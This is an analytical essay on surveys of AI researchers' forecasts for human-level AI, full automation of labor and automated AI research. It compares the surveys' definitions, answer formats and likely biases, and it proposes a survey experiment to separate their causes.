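The median dates are 20 and 60 years away, a gap of 40 years, but the median lead is 10 years. To measure the lead that researchers expect, someone would have to ask the same people for both dates or ask about the lead directly.

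### "AI researcher" within the occupation block

The survey contains one such comparison, because everyone in the occupation group gave dates for both "AI researcher" and FAOL. These respondents did not expect AI research to be the last job automated. In the 2016 raw medians, it becomes automatable 25 years before FAOL at 10% probability, 40 years before at 50% and 100 years before at 90%.

The combined forecasts by region are more mixed. In the regional figures that Grace and colleagues published for 2016, "AI researcher" comes 51 years before FAOL among people who studied in Europe and 45 years before it among those who studied in North America, but five years after it among the small group who studied in Asia. In the 2023 chart, "AI researcher" again comes before FAOL.

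Most respondents who compared AI research with all other jobs expected it to be automated decades before the last jobs. AI research looks like the final step only when we compare their date for automating it with an HLMI date from a different group. "Researchers expect AI to automate everything else before AI research" is therefore a poor summary of the survey.

### Rapid progress after HLMI

A 40-year gap between automated AI research and FAOL is also odd because machines that could do AI research better and more cheaply than people might be expected to speed up the automation of the remaining jobs. The survey has three questions about such a speed-up, which AI Impacts groups under "intelligence explosion". Each respondent who got this topic answered one of them.

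Two of the questions concern what happens after HLMI. One asks how likely global technological improvement is to become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI and within thirty. The other asks about machines that are "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same periods. The remaining question doesn't mention HLMI and asks respondents to judge an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

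The median answers for 2023, from the AI Impacts results page, were:

| Question | Answers | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The 2016 medians were the same, except that the last figure was 50%. Individual views varied a lot. In 2016, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50% for faster progress within two years, and from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines.

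Of the 299 people who judged the feedback argument in 2023, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The question about professions connects HLMI with jobs without depending on the meaning of "task". Machines that are vastly better than people at all professions have nearly reached FAOL by definition, though they might still cost more. The median respondent in 2016 gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI, and HLMI itself had a 10% chance within 20 years. Together these suggest at least a 5% chance of FAOL within 50 years, if the date of HLMI doesn't affect how quickly vastly better machines follow. The occupation group's median was 3%. This conflict is much smaller than the thousandfold one and might just be noise.

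It is less clear whether these answers fit HLMI, which by definition can already do all AI research. Someone who believes strongly in the feedback loop would therefore expect much more than a 10% or 20% chance of a dramatic change within two years. But there are at least three coherent reasons to give a low answer.

The first is delay in adoption. HLMI is defined by feasibility, so companies could spend much of the two years deciding whether to use the new machines, building them and learning to trust them.

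Respondents may also think that more research effort wouldn't help enough. In 2016, AI Impacts asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort, and the median answer was 30% less. For a much smaller fall in the cost of computing, it was 50% less. Suppose progress is proportional to some power of researcher effort. If halving effort leaves 70% of the progress, the power is about 0.51, and progress ten times as fast would require almost 90 times the effort. HLMI only has to be slightly better and cheaper than people, and the labs might not have enough computing power to run that many machine researchers. (The calculation is about AI progress, while the survey question is about technology in general, so it's only a rough guide.)

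Finally, if machines take over AI research twenty years before HLMI, most of the acceleration could come in those twenty years. The two questions that start from HLMI cover only what changes afterwards, so a respondent who expected an early and dramatic speed-up could still give a low number.

The low two-year answers therefore fit both a long lead for automated AI research and no lead. The feedback question is more useful because it assumes that AI research has been automated. Someone who accepts the argument should find it hard to put 40 years between "AI researcher" and FAOL, since progress that takes 40 years at today's pace would take four at ten times the pace. The 2023 data could show whether respondents see this connection. AI Impacts assigned the topics independently, so about 80 people should have both judged the feedback argument and given dates for "AI researcher" and FAOL.

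## Weaker definitions of human-level AI

If human-level AI means machines that can do every task, it can't arrive before machines can do AI research, because that is one of the tasks. Under a weaker definition, either could come first. Suppose human-level AI means machines that match a typical worker at most jobs. If AI research is unusually hard, machines could reach that level while people still do the research. But AI research could also be automated first, while machines are still clumsy at nursing, plumbing and other jobs that need manual skill.

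Experts have disagreed about whether AI will pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass as human, before it does Nobel-quality science. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey that asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) when AI would reach each milestone. One respondent expected the science to be easier, because a machine that clever would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass as a person. Another thought the Turing test requires the same intelligence plus a talent for faking human irrationality and emotion.

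*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the surveyed experts, as a group, gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of producing Nobel-quality science by 2045. The experts disagreed about which would come first, although the two dates alone suggest that they expected it to be the Turing test.

### The definitions in other surveys

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts later redefined. Müller and Bostrom's survey used it to mean a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later wrote that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, since it could refer to most kinds of profession or to the professions most people work in. "Typical human" is vague too, and one expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was.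 That vagueness matters for AI research because a machine could be better at it than a typical member of the public and still be useless to a lab.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reused this definition with a different group of experts.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) used percentages instead of "most". Respondents estimated when AI systems could do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". The paper defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do".

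*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) sets the bar for human-level AI at "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant". The tasks come from O\*NET, and machines must do them "better than the median human paid to do that task". For AI research, this means machines are compared with working AI researchers, which is a much more demanding standard than comparison with the public.

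| Survey | When | Respondents | Amount of work | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, first ESPAI round | 2016 | 259 | Every task | 2061 |
| Walsh, AI experts | Early 2017 | 200 | Most professions | 2061 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | Early 2017 | 101 | Most professions | 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Summer 2018 | 164 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
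| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Summer 2018 | 164 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 289 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |

Only the ESPAI definition covers all work, and only it requires machines to be cheaper than people. O\*NET covers hundreds of occupations, so everything AI researchers do would easily fit into the 10% of tasks that Zhang and colleagues left out. Even a 99% threshold doesn't guarantee that machines can do AI research.

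### Whether respondents react to the definition

If respondents read the definitions closely, they should give the easier milestones, "most professions" and "90% of tasks", much earlier dates than "every task".

AI Impacts made its 2016 definition stricter partly because it feared that people had taken the older one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The 2016 dates were later than those in earlier surveys. But Walsh's AI experts, who were given the older, easier definition the following winter, gave the same year as the combined ESPAI forecast for every task. So the stricter wording probably didn't make the date later.

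Differences between the samples are a more likely cause. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on AGI, and people who work on general AI may well expect it sooner. The median date was 2040 for this group and 2050 for the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors. Walsh's procedure also differed. His respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have made them more cautious. They then picked dates from a list with nothing between 2050 and 2075, so 2061 is an interpolation.

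Zhang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they surveyed authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 ESPAI. They also reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own averaging method, which put "every task" at 2058. Their own respondents gave 2060 for more than 90% of tasks. The forecast date for the easier milestone was therefore two years later, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Counted from the year of each survey, the waits were almost identical, at 42 and 41 years.

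Researchers may have come to expect later dates by 2019, which would have hidden the effect of the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues had also recontacted everyone who answered in 2016, and they matched the old and new forecasts of 49 people who got the original "every task" wording both times. This group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. If the whole field's forecast had moved by the same 14 years, the 2019 date for "every task" would have been about 2072, 12 years later than the date for the 90% definition.

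But the shift in this group wasn't statistically significant, and it appeared in only one answer format:

- **Fixed years (22 people):** the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.
- **Fixed probabilities (27 people):** the median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40.

Other results also count against growing pessimism. The new respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 specific milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. They did so even though Zhang and colleagues had made the milestones harder by requiring that someone achieve them publicly, not just have the ability to. Respondents in the 2022 ESPAI round put "every task" at 2060, almost the same date as in 2016.

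Zhang and colleagues told only the re-interviewed group to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Without that assumption, the new respondents may have given slightly later dates, which would hide part of the effect of an easier definition. Samples of this size could also miss a difference of a few years, though they would be much less likely to miss one of several decades.

### When the same people see several thresholds

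Respondents do react to the definition when they can compare thresholds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked everyone about all three shares of tasks, from the lowest to the highest. For the two higher shares, they also asked about a single broadly capable system, as opposed to many specialised systems working on different tasks. These were the median waits for an even chance:

| Share of paid tasks | Many systems together | One broad system |
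|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the expected wait for many systems together, and the number of people whose answers implied "never" rose from 6 to 15. In October 2022, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave "weak AGI" an even chance of arriving by 2028 and "strong AGI" an even chance by 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of AI forecasts.

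When people give the same date for 90% of tasks and for every task, the more likely explanation is that a percentage means little to them until they have another one to compare it with. They may instead have a good reason, such as expecting a machine able to do 90% of human work to learn the rest almost immediately. But that can't have been the usual view among the people Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed, since their medians for 90% and 99% were 25 years apart.

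The dates also depend on who is asked and how. For 90% of tasks, Gruetzemacher and colleagues got a date 17 years earlier than Zhang and colleagues. Some of Gruetzemacher's respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, and they gave earlier dates than the other respondents. The survey also used only the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier dates. Its respondents had just given a date for 50% of tasks, which may have made their next answer earlier.

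In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents who expected specific milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect human-level AI early, which is another sign that people don't base their forecasts on particular tasks. Each person judged only three milestones, so the test could have missed a weak relationship. Walsh found that people who thought more occupations were at risk gave earlier dates for human-level AI, but respondents had just spent most of the survey thinking about occupations.

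### Reading an order from two dates

If people give about the same date for AI that can do 90% of tasks as for AI that can do every task, they are forecasting a loose idea of human-level AI rather than the stated definition. Many ESPAI respondents may have been imagining machines that do most human work, and such machines could arrive before AI research is automated.

But the matching dates don't prove that respondents had the weaker definition in mind. Zhang's respondents could have read "almost all tasks" as "all tasks", in which case both groups were forecasting the stronger kind of AI. We therefore can't infer an order under either definition by subtracting one date from the other. In the 2016 raw medians, "AI researcher" came ten years after HLMI, much less than the 25 years that Gruetzemacher's respondents put between two versions of nearly all tasks.

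The problem gets worse when a list of forecasts leaves out the definitions. In its table of human-level AI forecasts, AI Impacts gives 2074 for the Gruetzemacher survey, which matches the combined forecast for one broad system that does 99% of tasks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2068 for the same survey. Neither date is wrong, but a reader who wanted the date for 90% of tasks would need 2043.

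### Thresholds for automated AI research

"Automated AI research" can also mean several things. In ESPAI, the AI researcher question covers the whole job and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the feedback question describes a scenario in which AI systems do "nearly all research and development". Some recent forecasters ask when AI will match the best human researchers.

None of these automatically includes the others. Take three invented systems:

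- One does AI research as well as the best person in the field but costs $50 million a year to run. It matches the best researchers, but most human researchers are cheaper.
- Another is a little better than an ordinary AI researcher and costs $5,000 a year. It arguably makes the occupation automatable, since the definition compares machines with "human workers" and not with the best of them, but it doesn't match the best researchers.
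- A third does 95% of the work in every field of research, while people choose the projects. It does nearly all research and development, but the job of AI researcher isn't fully automatable.

The "nearly all research and development" milestone could come before full automation of AI researchers, because it leaves some work to people. It could also come later, because it covers chemistry and medicine as well as AI. It also requires that AI systems are doing the work, while the ESPAI definition requires only that machines could do it.

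The difference between automating one piece of research and automating a researcher's whole job is especially easy to overlook. AI Impacts warned that readers of the 2016 results might conclude that AI research is harder than mathematics research, "when really the '-er' is all-important". The AI date was for the whole job of an AI researcher, while the mathematics date was only for the task of proving theorems.

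The 2023 combined forecasts from Grace and colleagues show how much depends on this choice:

| Research milestone | Even-chance date | Compared with HLMI (2047) |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2035 | 12 years earlier |
| Run a study and write a publishable paper | 2042 | 5 years earlier |
| Automate the occupation "AI researcher" | After 2050 | Later |

The order of the first two rows is consistent with the definitions. Someone could cite the publishable paper as evidence that researchers expect AI to automate research before everything else, or cite the occupation as evidence of the opposite. But a paper is only part of a researcher's work, so its early date doesn't remove the contradiction between the forecasts for HLMI and the occupation.

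### How a threshold can reverse the order

Omar, an invented respondent, has fixed and coherent expectations. He thinks machines will be able to do 90% of paid tasks in 25 years, 99% in 50 and every task in 70. He expects AI to write publishable machine learning papers in 15 years and to do an AI researcher's whole job in 35.

| Research milestone | Human-level means 90% of tasks | Human-level means 99% of tasks | Human-level means every task |
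|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable paper | Research first, by 10 years | Research first, by 35 years | Research first, by 55 years |
| Whole job | Human-level AI first, by 10 years | Research first, by 15 years | Research first, by 35 years |

Whether Omar expects AI research to be automated before human-level AI depends on how the two are defined. With the 90% definition, his dates put automation of the whole job ten years after human-level AI. Raising the threshold to 99% reverses the order, as does asking about a publishable paper instead of the whole job. In the last column, no coherent set of dates could put the automation of AI research after human-level AI.

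Real medians can produce the same reversal, but only by a small margin. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 2016 ESPAI median for "AI researcher" was 50 years, or 2066. That is 23 years after Gruetzemacher's date for 90% of tasks but two years before the date for 99%. The two surveys had different respondents and took place two years apart, so the two-year lead could easily be noise.

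## Why asking about occupations gives later dates than asking about tasks

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about machine learning research both as a task and as a job. The task was to turn a one-sentence research question into a conference-quality paper without further help, and the combined forecast for it was 2042, five years before the forecast for HLMI. The job was described only as "AI researcher", and its forecast was later than the one for HLMI.

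Grace and colleagues put all the 2023 milestones on one chart. These are some of the later ones, in order:

| Milestone | Asked about as | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | Occupation | 2033–35 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | Task | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Task | 2035–42 |
| Run a study and write a publishable paper | Task | 2042 |
| Prove publishable theorems | Task | 2045 |
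| HLMI | Every task | 2047 |
| Solve a long-unsolved math problem | Task | 2050 |
| Surgeon | Occupation | After 2050 |
| AI researcher | Occupation | After surgeon |
| FAOL | Every occupation | 2116 |

(Where the chart has no printed year, the range comes from the milestones on either side.)

Asking about an occupation doesn't always give a later date than asking about HLMI. Respondents expect truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated well before HLMI. The two late jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, are the ones that require years of professional training.

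### What the job adds to the paper

The paper task begins after someone has chosen the research question, which many researchers would call the hardest part. It also doesn't specify how often the machine must succeed, so a machine that wrote one acceptable machine learning paper in ten attempts might pass. The theorem task, by contrast, requires a machine to succeed "routinely".

The job can also involve many other tasks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers monitoring training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping finished models available to users. A conference paper may need very little of this. Many survey respondents were academics, whose jobs include less of this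 work and more teaching and grant writing. Some of the tasks might also disappear if machines did the research. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarizes key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways.

It's reasonable to expect the whole job to be automated years after the paper-writing task. But choosing a question and rescuing a training run are also tasks that HLMI would have to do, so respondents who had them in mind should have given a later date for HLMI too. Their HLMI date is only five years after writing a paper and two years after proving publishable theorems, so they may have been imagining a machine that is very good at well-defined assignments.

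The HLMI group probably didn't get that idea from the survey's list of tasks. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts labelled the HLMI question "1 of 7" and the task questions "5 of 7", so the group hadn't seen any of the tasks when they answered. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, but the gap between HLMI and FAOL was even larger in 2022.

Respondents may also believe that a job is more than a list of tasks. Autor (2026) raises a version of this idea in the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, asking whether economists can think of AI as automating tasks or need "a richer notion of jobs". Autor says the distinction matters more when jobs bundle tasks together, because the same task can then have a different role in each occupation. For example, reading a scan is different work for someone who files a report than for a surgeon who is about to operate. This view would give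 a respondent a sincere reason to choose a late date for surgeons, but it wouldn't justify an early date for HLMI.

### Hard cases that come to mind

On its page about the 2016 results, AI Impacts wrote that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". This may be because concrete jobs remind people of obstacles. Someone who has just thought about surgery may remember that operations go wrong in unexpected ways, but on reading "every task" may think of things machines can nearly do already.

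A theory from psychology predicts this difference. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that an event usually seems more likely when its description lists specific possibilities. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

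There are hundreds of ways that people could still be better than machines at some job in 2050, one for each job. Naming surgeons and AI researchers makes a few of these ways explicit, which should make respondents think this outcome is more likely and FAOL by 2050 less likely. The HLMI group is not reminded of specific jobs. If this explains the gap, the HLMI date is too early because respondents overlooked jobs that are hard to automate.

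But this is an inference from experiments on other subjects. Everyone who gave a date for FAOL had first seen the list of jobs, so the difference that AI Impacts described could come from the list, from the word "occupation" or from something else in the block.

Walsh's 2017 survey gives some reason to doubt that thinking about jobs is enough to make forecasts later. His AI experts had just considered 70 occupations, yet their date for human-level AI matched the 2016 ESPAI forecast for HLMI rather than the much later one for FAOL. However, Walsh asked about "most" professions, so his experts could think of a very hard job and still exclude it from their forecast.

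In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of adding an example. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave a random half of the respondents one more example of such research than the other half. The extra example made no significant difference among 1,329 people. This result is only weak evidence about the job list, because the question was about priorities rather than dates and the example didn't describe an obstacle.

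### The last occupation as an anchor

Just before the FAOL question, respondents name a job they expect to be among the last to become automatable and give dates for it. Those dates might act as an anchor, pulling respondents' FAOL estimates towards them.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Although the wheel had nothing to do with the question, the median estimate was 25% when it stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

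In the 2016 raw medians, the date for the last occupation is close to the date for FAOL, at 100 years against 90. Respondents would give close dates if they anchored on the last occupation, but also if they reasoned carefully. All jobs are automatable as soon as the last one is, so a thoughtful respondent could repeat their earlier answer.

Anchoring on the last occupation also can't explain the late date for "AI researcher", because respondents answer that question first. They also don't seem to have felt that each job in the list had to be automated later than the one before. In 2016, the median wait for retail salespeople was less than half the wait for surgeons, who come just before them in the list.

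Better evidence exists that numbers can shift forecasts about AI in general. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Those who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to the different versions of the question were nearly six orders of magnitude apart. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they know the subject and have quantitative training. The occupation block also differs from that study because the only dates that could act as anchors are the ones respondents have just written themselves.

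### Errors in combining many events

FAOL and HLMI each happen only if many other events all happen, and people are known to be bad at judging such conjunctions.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid if they drew red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag of marbles that was 90% red. Another paid if they drew red once from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the first bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the second had a 50% chance. People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen because their estimates stay too close to the high probability of each event.

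On its own, this error would make the dates for both HLMI and FAOL too early. It could produce the gap between them only if it were much stronger for HLMI, perhaps because the job list makes the difficulty of FAOL more obvious.

The 2016 medians also suggest that respondents weren't combining the jobs as separate events. Take the chances of automation within 50 years for truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons, AI researchers and the written-in last occupation. If these were independent, the chance of all five would be

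0.95 × 0.915 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.035 ≈ 0.15%,

and the chance of all occupations would be lower still. The median for FAOL was 3%, about twenty times higher. Respondents seem to have assumed that once machines could do the hardest job, they could do the rest too. That's a sensible assumption if the same general technology would automate all of them. (Medians don't have to behave like one person's beliefs, so this is only a rough check.)

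FAOL therefore looks late because respondents expected one particular job to take a very long time to automate. Errors in combining hundreds of jobs don't seem to matter much, and they couldn't explain the date for "AI researcher", since that question is about a single occupation.

Tversky and Kahneman studied a more closely related mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. As in ESPAI, the contradiction was between two groups of experts, not within one person's answers.

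The 2023 answers about AI risk follow the same pattern, with a higher probability for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general. In both cases, though, the extra detail suggested how the event might happen, which could make it easier to imagine. "Every task" doesn't suggest how HLMI might happen, and it is vaguer than "AI researcher". These results show that experts can easily give an event a higher probability than something it implies, but not why the respondents did so with HLMI.

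### Slipping from feasibility to adoption

Perhaps the HLMI group estimated when machines could do the work, while the occupation group estimated when employers would replace people. If so, the gap between their dates should be roughly as long as adoption takes. If people expect adoption to take equally long whenever the technology arrives, the gap should also be about the same at every probability.

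The raw medians from the fixed-probabilities format allow a rough test. The 2023 figures come from Adamczewski.

| Years until | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 2016 | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| **Difference, 2016** | **35** | **50** | **100** |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| **Difference, 2023** | **35** | **50** | **50** |

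The 2023 answers fit a delay of 35 to 50 years quite well. The 2016 answers fit less well, because the difference doubles between the 50% and 90% points. Most of the numbers are round and other causes could produce a similar pattern, so the answers only mildly support the adoption explanation.

The instructions in the 2022 questionnaire are evidence against the explanation that the occupation group gave later dates because it was predicting adoption rather than feasibility. AI Impacts told the HLMI group once to consider feasibility and not adoption. It told the occupation group twice, first in the definition of an automatable job and again when asking for the last occupation to be automated. Still, people skim instructions, and "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works.

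The spread of the answers suggests that respondents may have understood the FAOL question in different ways. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities people gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near one. The HLMI answers were not split as strongly. We would expect two clusters if some people were thinking of feasibility and others of adoption, whereas a bias that delayed everyone's date by a similar amount wouldn't create them by itself. But people could also disagree this sharply about feasibility. The answer formats may also contribute to the split, because people given the fixed-years format gave no probabilities for years after 2073, so their values for 2080 and 2100 come from a fitted curve.

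People naturally distinguish between AI being able to do their tasks and losing their jobs. A researcher at Epoch AI, writing about whether AI could take over their own work, gave AI a 50% chance of being able to transfer a finished article to the group's websites by mid-2028. The researcher made similar forecasts for other parts of the work, but added that this didn't mean losing the job by early 2029. Someone who answered the occupation questions with their own employment in mind could easily give a later date than the survey's definition requires.

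### Judging one's own job

AI researchers may also think that their own work is unusually hard to automate, as workers in general seem to think about theirs. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work now done by humans within 50 years, yet 80% of workers expected their own jobs to still exist in their current form by then. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since a particular job could survive while much other work changed, but most workers can't be exceptions to a general trend.

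If AI researchers have the same bias, they should date the automation of their own job later than outsiders would. ESPAI surveyed only AI researchers, so it can't test this. AI researchers should also date the automation of their own job later than that of similar jobs. They did give "AI researcher" a later date than "surgeon", but people outside the field might agree with that order.

The answers to the task questions don't show the same pattern. Respondents expected AI to write publishable machine learning papers three years before it could prove publishable theorems, which is odd if they wanted to believe that their own kind of research was special.

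AI researchers also distinguish between parts of their own work. Those interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected coding to be automated first. They saw problems with reasoning, novelty and reliability as obstacles. They didn't claim that AI could do none of their work, but they may have been biased towards seeing the most prestigious part as the safest from automation.

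AI researchers could give a late date for automating their own job without being biased, because they know about the failed experiments and awkward decisions that outsiders don't see. They might be right about their own job and too optimistic about automating surgery, where they know less about what can go wrong.

The number of people who skipped the question is another small clue. The AI researcher question in the fixed-probabilities format was the most skipped question in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues report that 90.3% of the roughly 400 people who saw it answered, so about 40 left it blank.

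Respondents may have skipped the question about AI researchers because they were unsure what "AI researcher" includes or were uncomfortable predicting their own replacement. It might also be chance, since a few dozen blanks are not many and some question had to have the most. If people had skipped it because they believed AI would never replace researchers and didn't know how to write "never" as a number of years, even more should have skipped the last occupation and FAOL, which respondents placed further away. Tiredness should also have led to more blanks on those two questions, because they come later in the block.

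### An experiment to separate the causes

A new survey could separate most of these explanations by changing one part of the block at a time. It would randomly assign each respondent to one of the groups below, and all groups would get the same answer format and the same instruction to assume undisrupted science.

| Group | Questions, in order | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | HLMI | Starting point for comparison |
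| Occupations only | FAOL | Whether "occupation" gives later dates by itself |
| Job list | Four named jobs, then FAOL | Whether thinking about specific jobs delays FAOL |
| Job list before tasks | Four named jobs, then HLMI | Whether the same list delays HLMI |
| Last job | Four named jobs, a written-in last job, then FAOL | Whether naming a last job adds a further delay |
| First job | Four named jobs, a written-in job that will be among the first automated, then FAOL | Whether an irrelevant early date pulls FAOL earlier |
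| Two dates | Four named jobs, each with separate dates for feasibility and adoption, then FAOL | Whether respondents had been mixing up the two |

If hard cases are the main cause, the FAOL date without the job list should be close to the HLMI date, and adding the list should make both later. If the wording matters most, the FAOL date should be late even without the list. The group that names an early job helps distinguish anchoring from reasoning. The date for the first job has no logical bearing on the date for the last, so if naming an early job makes people expect FAOL sooner, it must be acting as an anchor. If respondents had been partly answering about adoption instead of feasibility, asking about adoption separately should make their feasibility dates earlier.

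Explaining the gap between the dates for the paper and the job would require a different set of questions, with each group of respondents answering one. The first group would estimate when a machine could write a publishable paper. The second would be asked about a machine that also chooses the research question, and the third about one that runs several projects for a year. The fourth question would add that the machine must be cheaper than a human researcher, and the last group would see only the job title "AI researcher". If the dates get later gradually from group to group, respondents are probably reacting to what the job includes. A large jump at the last group would mean that something else about the job title affects their answers.

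To test whether people are biased about their own jobs, the organisers could ask both AI researchers and surgeons when each occupation will be automated. If each profession gives its own job a later date than the other profession does, the organisers could have some respondents read a detailed list of what both jobs involve before answering. If the gap shrinks, that would suggest outsiders hadn't known enough about the job. If it stays the same, bias becomes more likely, although a list can't convey everything that experience does.

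The experiment wouldn't need a huge sample to detect large effects. In 2023, the middle 70% of FAOL answers ran from 20 to 200 years. If the logarithms of waiting times roughly follow a bell curve, a comparison of two groups of about 40 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the typical wait. With 100 people per group, it would have the same chance of detecting an increase of about 55%. The raw median for FAOL in 2023 was 3.5 times the one for HLMI, so a cause that explained most of the gap should be easy to detect. Seven groups of 100 would total 700 people, fewer than the 774 who gave usable FAOL answers that year.

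Interviews would be a useful first step. AI Impacts tested its new questions for 2023 by discussing them with computer science graduate students and others. Asking a few dozen researchers to think aloud while answering the HLMI and occupation questions would show what they picture when they read "every task". At the end, each person could compare the two definitions and decide which of their dates to change.

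## How the answer format and the averaging method change the gap

How far the forecast date for "AI researcher" falls after the date for HLMI depends partly on how respondents enter their answers and how analysts combine them. The gap can be zero, ten years or more than half a century in the 2016 answers alone.

### Later dates in the fixed-years format

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and within 34 years in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues calculated each date from more than 800 people's answers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, combines the two groups' answers. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023.

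The raw medians also differ by a factor of two. In the 2023 figures that Adamczewski reports, the median answer reaches 50% after 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 40 in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years format also produces later dates for occupations. The median fixed-years respondent gave retail salespeople a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043, but only about 15% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or later.

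In 2016 the effect on HLMI was smaller. In a regression in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, the dates by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance were about 30% closer in the fixed-probabilities format, after controlling for region, gender, citations and seniority. Grace (2022) found the effect again in the 2022 HLMI answers. The effect isn't peculiar to AI researchers, since Grace mentions in *Some survey results!* (2017) that the team had seen it when testing most of the same questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

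The effect is much stronger for some questions than for others. The 2016 medians from AI Impacts allow a direct check whenever the date from one format happens to be a year that the other format asked about:

| Event | Years ahead | Chance, fixed-probabilities format | Chance, fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Publishable theorems | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
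| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The formats agree about truck drivers and disagree most about AI researchers. In the fixed-probabilities format, proving publishable theorems and automating AI researchers have the same even-chance date, 50 years away. In the fixed-years format, the theorems are four times as likely by then. (Only 31 people answered the question about theorems, so that row is rough.)

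The answer format has little effect on forecasts for events expected soon. In 2016, 15 of the 32 tasks reached a 50% chance at exactly ten years in the fixed-probabilities format. Among respondents given the other format, the median chance at ten years was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% assumes that it will. A respondent who thinks AI will probably never replace AI researchers has to type "never" or make up a very large number. In the fixed-years format, they can type 0%. That would explain why the formats differ so much on an event that many respondents considered remote, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

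### Which format is more accurate

The 2017 paper found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature on which format gives better predictions. Earlier surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists studying forecasts had used fixed values. Grace and colleagues therefore treated the two formats equally and averaged over them.

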